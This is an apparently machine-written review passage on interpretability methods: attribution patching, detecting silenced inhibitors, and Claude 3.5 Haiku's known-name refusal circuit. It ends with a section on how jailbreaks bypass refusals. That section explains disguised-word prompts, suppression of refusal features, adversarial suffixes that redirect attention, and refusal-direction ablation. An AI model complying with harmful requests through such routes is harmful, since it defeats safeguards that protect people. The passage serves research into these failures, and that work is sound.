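Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, combine estimates with a small amount of real patching. Their method, Guided-AP, uses the fact that many estimates on the same prompt are wrong in the same direction. In the main experiments, it patches 256 neurons per layer. Of these, 64 are a sample drawn evenly from neurons with small, medium and large estimates, and the other 192 are the neurons with the largest estimates. The method adds the median error in the sample to every estimate it doesn't check.

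On Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. The table gives the total error on the names task as a share of the total effect, and the time each method took on one layer of 14,336 neurons. Apart from attribution patching alone and full patching, each method patched or corrected a selected group of neurons.

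| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.61 |
| AtP*, then patching | 1.29% | 3.46 |
| Curvature correction, one step | 1.32% | 18.69 |
| Curvature correction, five steps | 1.31% | 169.23 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons. For a single layer and a short prompt, patching every neuron can therefore be better, and approximations are needed only when there are many layers, positions or prompts.

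Zhang and colleagues also measured each attention head's typical error on 50 prompts and used it to correct the estimates on later prompts. This reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual prompts. On the names task, it increased the error by 52% in Qwen2.5 7B, where the heads' earlier errors predicted later ones poorly. The researchers had measured heads mainly on prompts with large estimates, where the errors may not have been typical.

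### A fully silenced inhibitor

None of these experiments tests disinhibition directly, but the three-unit network provides a simple test. In the run with S = 1, S keeps the inhibitor B silent, and patching S to 0 lowers Y by 2. The next table gives each method's estimate of the patching effect, first with the two ReLUs and then with GELUs in their place.

| Method | Effect of patching S, ReLU | Effect of patching S, GELU |
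|---|---|---|
| Real patching | −2 | −2.62 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | +0.52 |
| Curvature correction, one step | 0 | −1.00 |
| Curvature correction, five steps | −2.4 | −2.85 |
| Relevance patching | 0 | −0.95 |
| Interaction-aware backpropagation | 0 | +0.52 |

With ReLU, the gradient and the curvature for S are both zero at S = 1, so the one-step correction changes nothing. The correction also assumes that the slope changes smoothly along the whole path, which isn't true of ReLU because its slope jumps. GELU and SiLU, the activation functions in the models Zhang and Wang tested, satisfy this assumption. Relevance patching fails for the same reason as the gradient, because ReLU multiplies a negative sum by 0. Interaction-aware backpropagation changes only softmax, rescaling and multiplication steps, none of which this network has. GradDrop can't help either, since blocking a layer never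 creates a gradient where there was none.

The five-step correction succeeds because some of its points lie outside the flat region. The slope is 0 at S = 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and 6 at S = 0.4 and 0.2, so the estimate is 2 × 6 × (−0.2) = −2.4. This success depends on where the points fall. If B responds five times as steeply, so that B = ReLU(5 − 10S), Y changes only while S is between 0.43 and 0.5. None of the five points is in that range, so the estimate returns to 0, although the true effect is still −2.

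With GELU, the one-step correction fixes attribution patching's sign error, and R is 2.9, so a researcher would know to check S. Making B five times steeper makes the correction fail here too. The corrected estimate is +0.006 when the true effect is −1.95, because GELU is almost perfectly flat that far below zero. R is then about 24, so a researcher would still know to check S.

With ReLU, the first-order estimate for S is exactly 0, so computing R would require dividing by zero. Zhang and Wang treat R as infinite in that case, so their procedure flags S. But it also flags every irrelevant unit with a zero estimate, and the one-step correction still returns 0 for S. Patching B from 0 to 1 has an estimated effect of −3 and a true effect of −2, but there is no curvature, so R is 0 and the estimate looks reliable.

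Guided-AP is unlikely to find S if it is one of thousands of units. S has an estimate of zero, so it is at the bottom of the list for checking, and the method patches it only if it is in the random sample. With 64 samples from 14,336 neurons, the chance of that is 1 in 224. Otherwise S receives the same small shift as every other unchecked neuron. That shift is based on the median error, so it does not correct for an atypical case like the release of a silenced inhibitor.

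Kramár and colleagues describe an extension of their softmax fix to MLP neurons that can find S in this run with less computation. The extension is for estimating the effect of a single connection. It uses a linear estimate for the neuron's sum and then recomputes the activation function exactly. Patching S from 1 to 0 moves B's sum from −1 to 1, so B rises from 0 to 1. Multiplying this change by B's gradient of −3 gives −3, which is too large in magnitude but not a false negative. In the run with S = 0, the estimate is still 0, because Y is then the flat unit and the gradient has to pass through it.

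The estimate also depends on where a researcher patches B. Patching B after its ReLU gives an estimate of −3, while patching the sum before the ReLU gives 0. Kramár and colleagues use the value after the activation function for all their neurons because the output responds to it more linearly. Zhang and Wang's results support this choice. For GELU neurons, their correction removed 56% to 67% of the error in estimates made before the activation function, but only 2% to 7% in estimates made after it, which had much less error to correct.

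### Screening, checking and bounding what remains

Defenders of gradient estimates can reply that the estimates are used only to choose which units to patch, as Nanda intended. Kramár and colleagues patch the units with the largest estimates first. On the prompts they designed, AtP* missed only a small minority of the important units. They also propose a statistical test that bounds how large a missed effect could be among the units left unpatched.

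The test patches random subsets of units. Each unit joins a subset independently with a small probability p, such as 1% or 3%, and the researcher measures the combined effect of patching the whole subset. After many subsets, the estimate for one unit is

(average effect of subsets with the unit) − (average effect of subsets without it)

If effects are additive, the other units contribute equally to both averages and cancel. The spread of the measurements then gives an upper limit on the unit's effect at a chosen level of confidence, and the largest of these limits applies to all the unpatched units. The test uses real patching, so a zero gradient doesn't affect it. It can detect both S and B in the three-unit network, provided that the contrast input switches S off.

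With enough subsets, this test will detect two units with effects of +5 and −5, because many subsets will contain one without the other. If the researcher patched fixed groups instead and both units were in the same group, their effects would cancel and the test would miss them. The test also misses a single unit with a direct effect of +5.0 and an indirect effect of −4.9, because it bounds only the total effect, which is 0.1.

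Interactions between units are a more serious problem. Write σ for the extra effect of patching two units together, beyond the sum of their separate effects. Kramár and colleagues show that, if only pairs interact, the expected estimate for a unit is

its own effect + p · (sum of σ over all other units)

In the network with two redundant inhibitors, each has an effect of 0 while both are on, and σ is 2. With p at 3%, the expected estimate is 0.06. The test would correctly show that neither inhibitor matters much alone, but a researcher could mistakenly take this to mean that neither matters at all.

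Interactions can also hide a unit's own effect. Suppose patching a unit changes the output by 0.5, but the unit interacts with 1,000 others, with a σ of −0.05 for each pair. With p at 1%, the estimate is 0.5 − 0.01 × 50 = 0. It is unclear whether trained models contain such cases. A smaller p reduces the bias but requires more runs.

Effects can also cancel across prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that this happens often, so they average the absolute values of their attribution patching estimates. The subset test keeps the signs, so a unit that raises the score on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest has an average effect of zero. This could happen to the copy suppressor L10H7, which harms almost as many of GPT-2 small's predictions as it improves. Running the test separately on each pair of prompts would avoid the problem but need many more runs.

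Patching a sparse feature has no effect if the feature is at zero on both the original prompt and the contrast prompt, so a search can skip those features. Kramár and colleagues point out that most features are at zero on any one prompt and say that these have no effect, which would leave far fewer to patch. But a feature that is at zero on the original prompt and active on the contrast prompt can have a large effect when patched, as B does, and a search limited to features active on the original prompt would never test it.

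## How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether it knows a name

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers "Basketball" when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. When the question is about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model apologises and says it can't find a record of him. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to a group of features that favour an apology by default. Familiar names suppress these features, which allows the model to answer.

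The answer about Jordan therefore depends partly on features that are inactive, or nearly inactive, when the model gives it. The researchers' method normally shows only active features, so they had to find the inactive ones another way.

### How an attribution graph works

The method starts with a transcoder, which uses sparse features to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers. Each feature has an encoder vector, and the dot product of this vector with the residual stream is the feature's input. The feature's activation equals this input if it is above a threshold, and is zero otherwise. An active feature adds its decoder vector, multiplied by the activation, to the MLP output.

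Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLP layers with these features gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. That isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt they add error terms that make up the difference. They also fix the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run.

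Each feature's input is then a plain sum, and the attribution graph shows the terms of these sums as edges:

edge from s to t = a(s) · w(s, t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature, and w(s, t) is the combined weight of all direct routes from s to t, including those through the fixed attention patterns. A negative edge means that s inhibits t. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible output tokens.

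Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. To calculate influence, Ameisen and colleagues either take the absolute value of each edge, which keeps inhibitors in the ranking, or set negative edges to zero, which removes their influence.

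An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested such hypotheses by ablating features in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the known-name circuit is one of those successes.

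### Refusal as the default

For the Batkin prompt, Lindsey and colleagues traced the causes of the first token of the apology. Features related to sport raise the scores of sport names, but another group of features has a stronger effect in favour of the apology. The researchers call this group the "can't answer" features because they are also active in text where an assistant questions a user's premise or lacks the information to reply.

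The "can't answer" features are excited by features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and the assistant. They are therefore active by default, much as neurons in the basal ganglia fire steadily until another cell inhibits them. "Unknown name" features excite them further. The "unknown name" features also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, since the name's tokens and a general first-name feature activate them.

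The model's default of declining to answer questions about unfamiliar names is specific to the assistant format. When Lindsey and colleagues removed that format and had the model continue "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it completed the sentence with "pickleball". Training on ordinary text rewards plausible guesses, but later training teaches the assistant to avoid guessing.

For the Jordan prompt, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traced the causes of the "can't answer" features instead of the causes of the answer. The "can't answer" features were all inactive or weaker than in the Batkin prompt. Features for known people and for questions with known answers had negative edges into them, and features specific to Michael Jordan activated these inhibitors.

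The last step of the circuit is competition between outputs. Suppose the apology's first token has a logit of 8 and "Basketball" has a logit of 6. Ignoring all other tokens, "Basketball" has a probability of about 12%. If silencing the "can't answer" features lowers the apology's logit to 2, the probability of "Basketball" rises to 98%, though its logit is still 6. A researcher who measured only the "Basketball" logit would find no effect. The same can happen with the copy suppressor in GPT-2.

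### Changing the features by hand

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit in both directions. Raising the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, including chess. Inhibiting them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The first result shows that these features can make the model answer when it does not know the answer. The second result is weaker, because the model only sometimes expressed uncertainty and those words are not a full refusal.

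Contrary to one prediction, raising the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt did not produce a refusal, even though these features excite the "can't answer" features. This may be because the "known answer" features were still active and directly inhibiting the "can't answer" features. The unknown-name signal would then have had to overcome both that inhibition and the evidence for basketball.

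The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Strong interventions also do not show how much the features contribute at their usual strength. Exciting a whole population of cells with light has the same limitation.

Some of the effects on other features are also less informative than they look. During an intervention, Lindsey and colleagues hold activations in a range of layers at chosen values, which prevents indirect effects within that range. Effects on features in those layers therefore match the graph's direct edges automatically. They rely most on changes in the model's output, which don't have this problem.

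### A paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write

The same circuit may explain some invented answers. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a member of their own team, it said it couldn't confidently name one.

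In the Batson prompt, the "can't answer" features were active and the "known answer" features were not. Increasing the activity of the "known answer" features made the model invent a paper, and increasing it further strengthened the effect. In the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. Inhibiting these "known answer" and "known entity" features made the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features substantially more active, and eventually the model refused.

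Familiarity with the name was apparently enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model lacked the answer. The model then produced a plausible guess, as it did with pickleball. Familiarity explains why the model didn't refuse, but not why it named that particular paper, which probably reflects what it has learned about Karpathy's field.

If recognising a subject can release a wrong answer, training a model to refuse may be harder for familiar subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports results consistent with this. After training on 1,000 hallucinations of one kind, a Llama model refused 82% of new questions that tended to produce that kind. For another kind, in which the model's internal states depend on the particular subject, it refused only 28% and 33% in two versions of the training. The Karpathy error resembles the second kind, but the experiment didn't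 test whether a "known answer" circuit was responsible.

### Why the ordinary graph leaves the circuit out

The following table uses invented numbers to show the inputs to one "can't answer" feature with a threshold of 2.

| Source of input | Batkin | Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant-format features | +4 | +4 |
| "Unknown name" features | +2 | 0 |
| "Known answer" features | 0 | −6 |
| Total input | 6 | −2 |
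| Activation | 6 | 0 |

In the Jordan prompt, the feature's activation is zero, so any edge from it to the output is also zero. The graph therefore leaves out both the feature and the edge of −6 that suppressed it. A graph of the answer "Basketball" can still look complete. In the 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for Jordan raise the logit of "basketball" both directly and through features related to the sport. Such a graph explains why the model chose basketball over other sports, but not why it answered at all.

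The missing edge is easy to calculate because the "known answer" features are active. Researchers can add the "can't answer" feature to the graph by hand and see its inputs, but they have to know which of the millions of inactive features to add. Ameisen and colleagues point out that adding features by hand gives up a main advantage of the method, the ability to explore a prompt without a hypothesis.

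### How to find a silenced feature

Lindsey and colleagues solved this problem by pairing questions about known names with questions about unknown names and looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This reduces the search from millions of features to a manageable number, and Ameisen and colleagues expect the method to be important in much future work.

A difference between two prompts doesn't prove suppression, because a feature might be inactive in the Jordan prompt only because nothing excited it. The negative edges distinguish suppression from a lack of excitation. The comparison also needs one name the model knows and one it doesn't. If both prompts had named famous athletes, the "can't answer" features would probably have been inactive in both, and the comparison wouldn't have revealed them.

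Ameisen and colleagues propose another approach that needs no second prompt. A researcher would ablate active features and record which inactive features are "one ablation away" from becoming active. In the table, removing the −6 input raises the total in the Jordan prompt from −2 to 4, which is above the threshold, so the search would find the feature. For direct connections, a researcher could find these features without rerunning the model, by subtracting each edge from the total.

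This search could miss an inhibited feature if several others inhibit it redundantly. If two "known answer" features supplied −3 each, removing one would raise the input only to 1, and the "can't answer" feature would stay inactive. This could well happen in Haiku, where the inhibition came from groups of features. Some of the features that did turn on might also be irrelevant, since some of the millions of inactive features may be close to their thresholds by chance.

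Reading the weights avoids the dependence on a particular prompt, but it brings in interference. Because features share the residual stream, almost any two have some weight between them, even if they never appear in the same text. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the largest weights into a feature that promotes the names of games, and many came from features with no clear connection to games. They therefore rescale each weight by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

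filtered weight = w · average of a(s)·a(t) / average of a(t)

This removes much of the interference, but it also removes inhibition. Suppose s has an activation of 1 on half of all prompts, t has an activation of 1 on the other half, and the weight from s to t is −5. If s silences t completely, they are never active together, and the filtered weight is 0. If s only reduces t to 0.1, the filtered weight is −5 × 0.05/0.55, or about −0.45. The more completely one feature silences another, the closer the filtered weight is to zero. Co-occurrence data alone can't show whether two features are never active together because they are unrelated or because one suppresses the other.

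A method from October 2026 comes closer to a direct search. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, score features involved in refusing harmful requests, using transcoders for five open models:

score = drive × suppression × importance

A feature's drive is the dot product of its encoder with the residual stream. Its suppression is the total strength of the negative edges from active features. Its importance is the share of refusals that fail when the researchers set the feature to zero. Swain and Dutta standardise drive and suppression before multiplying them, so an average feature scores zero on each.

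The score doesn't require matched prompts, and it can use prompts on which the feature is inactive. But the method still uses a contrast to choose its candidates, selecting features that are more active on refused requests than on harmless ones in a collection of about 86,000 prompts. It therefore can't select a feature that is inactive throughout the collection.

Swain and Dutta also tested whether the negative edges reflect real inhibition. Multiplying the activations of a feature's suppressors by eight lowered the feature's activation by 42% on average, compared with 6% when they did the same to random active features in the same layers.

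The formula has two weaknesses. First, the method measures drive after the suppressors have written to the residual stream, so the result is what remains after suppression. In the Jordan column of the table, the measured drive would be −2, although the feature receives +4 from the assistant format. Adding the suppression back would correct this. Second, the standardised values can both be negative. A drive of −1.5 and a suppression of −2 give the same product as 1.5 and 2, so a feature with little drive and little suppression can get a high score.

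Nobody seems to have published a tested method that takes a single prompt, with no contrasting prompts at any stage, and lists the features that other features have silenced.

### Do other models use the same circuit?

Before the work on Haiku, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) reported features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active on one group but not the other across all four types of name. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

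To test whether these features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. When they raised the unknown-name feature, the model nearly always refused. Preventing the model from writing in that feature's direction greatly reduced refusals, and raising the known-name feature reduced them slightly. The features came from the version of the model without chat training, which suggests that chat training made use of an existing ability to distinguish familiar names.

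Raising the unknown-name feature also made Gemma refuse a question about a well-known basketball player, whereas a similar intervention in Haiku failed. The strength of the intervention could be one reason. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as large as the residual stream, and they used random features to control for the size of the change.

These results confirm that models represent whether a name is familiar and that this affects refusals. They don't establish disinhibition, because an unknown-name feature could excite a refusal that is otherwise absent. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives some support to this simpler account. In Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, adding a single direction in a late layer was enough to make the model begin a refusal. The study found no concentrated feature for inventing an answer in the models it tested,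 and concluded that models invent answers when they try to answer by default but lack a fact. If these models do answer by default, there is no refusal for a known name to suppress. The default may depend on how developers trained each model to handle questions it can't answer.

Researchers have made attribution graphs for several open models, but nobody seems to have reproduced the whole known-name circuit in one, including the silenced "can't answer" features. The examples in Lindsey and colleagues' later review of circuit tracing include finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas in Gemma 2 2B, interpreting ambiguous sentences in Llama 3.2 1B and choosing a larger number in GPT-2. One GPT-2 feature raises the scores of numbers above 11 and lowers those of smaller ones. The graph can show this suppression because the feature is active.

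In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits through the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, without using transcoders. They score neurons with relevance patching, so the attention patterns again stay fixed. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly. For the Dallas question, they found 257 high-scoring neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions fell into the same kinds of groups as Haiku's features, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

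Using neurons avoids the transcoder's reconstruction errors, and because the model's activation function is smooth, a suppressed neuron is rarely at exactly zero. But the method could miss a silenced inhibitor. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by a gradient and kept only neurons whose scores were at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. A neuron close to zero would usually fall below that limit, and a neuron with a negative score always would. In their experiments with paired inputs, they instead multiplied the gradient by the difference in activation between the two inputs, which can give a nonzero score to a neuron that is active only on the contrast input.

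### Suppression that works through attention

Ferrando and colleagues also found suppression that acts on attention, which an attribution graph with fixed attention can't show. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads copy facts about a name from its last token to the end of the question. Two of these heads, L18H5 and L20H3, attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-name feature reduced this attention, even when the name was known, and raising the known-name feature increased it. The effects were smaller in the 9B model.

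The unknown-name feature can therefore block an answer by reducing the flow of facts from the name, as well as through any effect it has on refusal features. With attention fixed, the graph shows what information moved between positions, but not which heads moved it or why they attended there. If suppression prevents a head from attending to the name, the edges through that head are close to zero.

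Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs in July 2025 to explain attention. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the residual streams at the query and key positions, with a fixed matrix W between them. Writing each stream as a sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs:

score = Σ a(i) · a(j) · (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

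where i is a feature at the query position, j is a feature at the key position, and v is a feature's direction. A negative term means that the pair reduces attention. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. To keep that calculation manageable, they use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders. The edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so they may be less reliable.

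For example, when Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, the combination of "banana" and "yellow" features raises the attention scores of heads that promote "Yes" and lowers those of heads that promote "No". The combination of "banana" and "red" does the opposite. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one at the query position, attention shifted from the first group of heads to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The original graphs would not have shown which heads were involved or why they attended where they did.

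Self-repair complicated another of their experiments. The prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". To stop the model from repeating the name, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of its attention heads. When they held the attention patterns of the other heads fixed, they needed to intervene on less than half as many, which suggests that some heads normally start attending to "Sally" when others stop.

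The method provides the negative terms, but a researcher must still inspect them by hand to find the important ones. The softmax makes this harder, because attention to one position can fall when the score of another rises, even if the first position has no negative term. Inactive features are again a problem, because each term contains the activations of two features and is zero if suppression has made either one inactive.

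Models with sparser attention could make the inspection easier. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained a version of GPT-2 whose heads attend to few positions, and traced the effects of features on queries and keys. Accounting for 90% of the total attribution took 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs in this model than in ordinary GPT-2. But the method gives pairs without attention a score of zero, so it would attribute nothing to a feature that had stopped a head from attending.

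None of the examples from Kamath and colleagues uses the Batkin and Jordan prompts, so it is still unclear how much of Haiku's known-name circuit works through attention, and whether that could explain why the original interventions had to be so strong.

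## Why a refusal did not start

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the question about Michael Jordan because other features suppress the ones that promote an apology. Similarly, when a model complies with a harmful request, the features that normally produce a refusal are inactive, and a graph of active features doesn't explain why. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's refusals.

### A jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku

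The Anthropic team that traced the known-name circuit also studied a jailbreak that partly worked on Haiku. The team asked for dangerous instructions in a prompt that disguised the subject. Haiku wrote out the disguised word, began to comply, and refused only after its first sentence. When the team asked for the same thing directly, Haiku refused at once.

In the graph of the direct refusal, features for the dangerous subject combine with the word "make" to activate features for making the dangerous thing. These activate features for harmful requests, which raise the score of "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals.

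In the jailbreak, separate features each promoted a piece of the disguised word, and Haiku never combined the pieces internally before writing them. The refusal features therefore initially had nothing to respond to. But this can't explain why Haiku continued once the word was in the text. The graphs for the next few words explained Haiku's output through copying and grammar, but they showed no strong route to a refusal and didn't explain why the refusal features stayed inactive. The team searched by hand for features related to harmful requests and found two plausible candidates, active at about 30% and 10% of their highest levels on the direct request.

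The team suspected that Haiku had represented both the subject and a request for instructions, but its attention heads had not combined them. To test this, they activated a "making" feature at the written word, at ten times the level it reached later in the response. This activated features for harmful requests, and Haiku could then refuse immediately. Boosting features for the subject in general never made refusal the most likely response and raised its probability to at most 6%.

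The "making" feature produced a refusal only when the team let attention patterns change. With the patterns frozen, heads can still carry altered information along the routes they were already using, but a change in a word's meaning can't make them start attending to it. Part of the refusal mechanism therefore seems to lie in where the heads attend, which the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues leave out. Freezing attention can also reverse a result. When the team switched off another group of features in the same jailbreak, Haiku refused directly with attention frozen but kept complying with attention free. The later graphs from Kamath and colleagues explain attention patterns, so they could be used to look for the missing step.

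Refusals that do start can be just as hard to explain. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes another disguised request, which Haiku refused. The researchers expected the same chain as in the direct refusal but found no features specific to making the dangerous thing. When they changed the request to a harmless one about detecting the dangerous thing, Haiku still refused, as though the user had asked how to make it. They traced the harmful-request features back and mostly reached error nodes, which represent the part of the computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

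### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

A refusal can fail to appear because other features suppressed the safeguard, because nothing triggered it, or because something else had a stronger effect on the output. The table uses invented numbers for one refusal feature with a threshold of 2.

| | Direct request, refused | Suppressed | Never triggered | Outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive input | +7 | +7 | +1 | +7 |
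| Negative input | −1 | −7 | −1 | −1 |
| Activation | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Logit of refusing | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Logit of complying | 5 | 5 | 5 | 11 |

All three failures can look the same in a graph that traces why the model complied. The suppressed and untriggered features have zero activation, so they have no edges. The outvoted feature is active, but it supports the refusal, so it may have no important route to the words the model wrote.

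Outvoting is the easiest to recognise. The feature's activation and the logit of refusing are close to their values on the direct request. If a researcher weakens whatever supports the compliant answer, the refusal should appear without any change to the safeguard. Haiku seems to have reached this state a few words into its response. Its "making" features were then at roughly 80% of their level on the direct request, but the probability of a refusal was only about 5%, because Haiku was more likely to finish the explanation it had begun. An instruction to reply with a single letter might have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions and measures how closely the model's internal state matches its refusal direction. A strong match while the model answers would suggest outvoting.

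A researcher can distinguish suppression from a missing trigger by switching off the feature's active inhibitors on the prompt where the model complied. The suppressed feature would rise from 0 to 7. The untriggered feature would receive an input of 1, below its threshold, and stay off. It should turn on if the researcher patches in the missing positive input from the direct request.

The experiment on Haiku resembles this last test. But a boost of ten times the natural level could also overpower an inhibitor, so the result supports the missing-trigger explanation without ruling out suppression. Checking the negative inputs to the refusal features and repeating the experiment at a natural level of activation would strengthen the case.

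### Do jailbreaks suppress safety features?

Swain and Dutta argue that some jailbreaks work by suppressing the features that support refusal. They used an automated attack to reword refused requests, without changing their substance, until the model complied. They then compared these features before and after the rewording. In Qwen3-1.7B, the suppression reaching one feature quadrupled, and the feature's activation fell from 59.6 to 11.9. In Qwen3-8B, six of the ten features they examined lost activation, and the suppression reaching each of the six rose to between 1.9 and 3.3 times its earlier level.

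Swain and Dutta conclude that the attack suppressed these six features and did not merely reduce their positive input. The ratios alone can't establish this. Suppression that rises from 1 to 4 has quadrupled, but it removes only 3 more units of input. The activation of the feature in Qwen3-1.7B fell by 47.7, and weaker positive input could explain some of that drop. Positive input clearly changed in other cases. One feature in Qwen3-8B became 10% more active although its suppression rose to 1.7 times the earlier level, and one in Gemma 3 4B lost 14% of its activation although its suppression fell slightly.

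Swain and Dutta's direct intervention is better evidence that suppression can stop a refusal. With the prompt unchanged, multiplying the activations of a feature's suppressors by eight turned 29% of refusals into compliance, compared with 5% for random active features. On jailbreak prompts, weakening the suppressors or restoring the feature to its earlier activation rarely brought the refusal back, so suppression of one feature is not usually the whole explanation. Swain and Dutta think several features contribute to a refusal, so restoring one is not enough.

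### Recognising harm without refusing

A refusal may not start because the model didn't recognise the harm, or because recognition didn't lead to refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished these cases by comparing the model's internal states at two positions. At the last token of the user's request, the states for harmful requests that the model accepted tended to resemble those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, they resembled those for requests that the model accepts. The model had apparently recognised the harm in these requests without going on to refuse them.

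To check that the first position reflects harmfulness, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. When they pushed its internal state in the harmfulness direction, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it in the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although such a push makes a model refuse harmless requests. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and suggests that some jailbreaks exploit this difference.

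Recognition must then activate whatever produces the refusal. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the attention heads that link the two. In Qwen3-8B, a head in layer 17, which Frank calls a gate, attends to the sensitive word, and later heads strengthen the refusal signal. The gate ranked only 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct contribution on 120 pairs of prompts, but patching identified it as a likely trigger. Removing it lowered the direct contributions of five of the six later heads tested. If such a gate stayed inactive, the refusal would lack a trigger, and a search by direct contribution would probably miss the reason.

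However, the gate does not fully control refusal. Patching it changed the measured difference between sensitive and ordinary prompts by only about 1%. In Phi-4-mini, ablating the corresponding head did not prevent any of the 30 test refusals.

### One refusal direction or several

These results complicate an influential finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in the residual stream whose removal sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the benefits of yoga.

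Arditi and colleagues also examined a jailbreak that adds a string of text to a harmful request. In a small Qwen model, this text reduced the refusal signal to about the level seen on harmless requests. The eight heads that contributed most to the signal had shifted their attention from the request to the added text. Arditi and colleagues describe the refusal direction as suppressed, but it is closer to missing its trigger, since the heads no longer pass on the harmful content. The inhibition happens one step earlier, where attention to the added text reduces attention to the request. The three explanations therefore apply to each unit separately, and a feature may lack a trigger because something suppressed the unit before it.

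Some recent evidence supports the single-direction view. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) ablated 3,000 connections that contribute to a refusal direction, which lowered the average log-odds of refusing from 4.9 to −9.7. Restoring only the model's value along that direction, in one layer, brought the log-odds back to 4.1, a recovery of 94%. The study doesn't claim that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

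Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found more variety in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. Adding any of them raised the refusal rate in much the same way, though the style of the refusals differed. With the direction for safety refusals removed, refusal rates in several other categories were still roughly 30% to 50%.

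*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals due to missing knowledge, like Haiku's apology about Michael Batkin. The two kinds share a dominant direction, but what the researchers derived from safety refusals transferred better to knowledge refusals than the reverse. The evidence that a single direction controls refusal was weakest in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing one candidate direction reversed only 4% of refusals on new requests, and removing another reversed none. Removing a third stopped most refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

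Many of these findings fit together if several groups of features feed a shared signal late in the model. Removing that signal would stop most refusals, whatever caused them, but would not reveal which group failed to act during a jailbreak. GPT-OSS-20B seems to have no such shared signal.

### Releasing an answer and building a refusal

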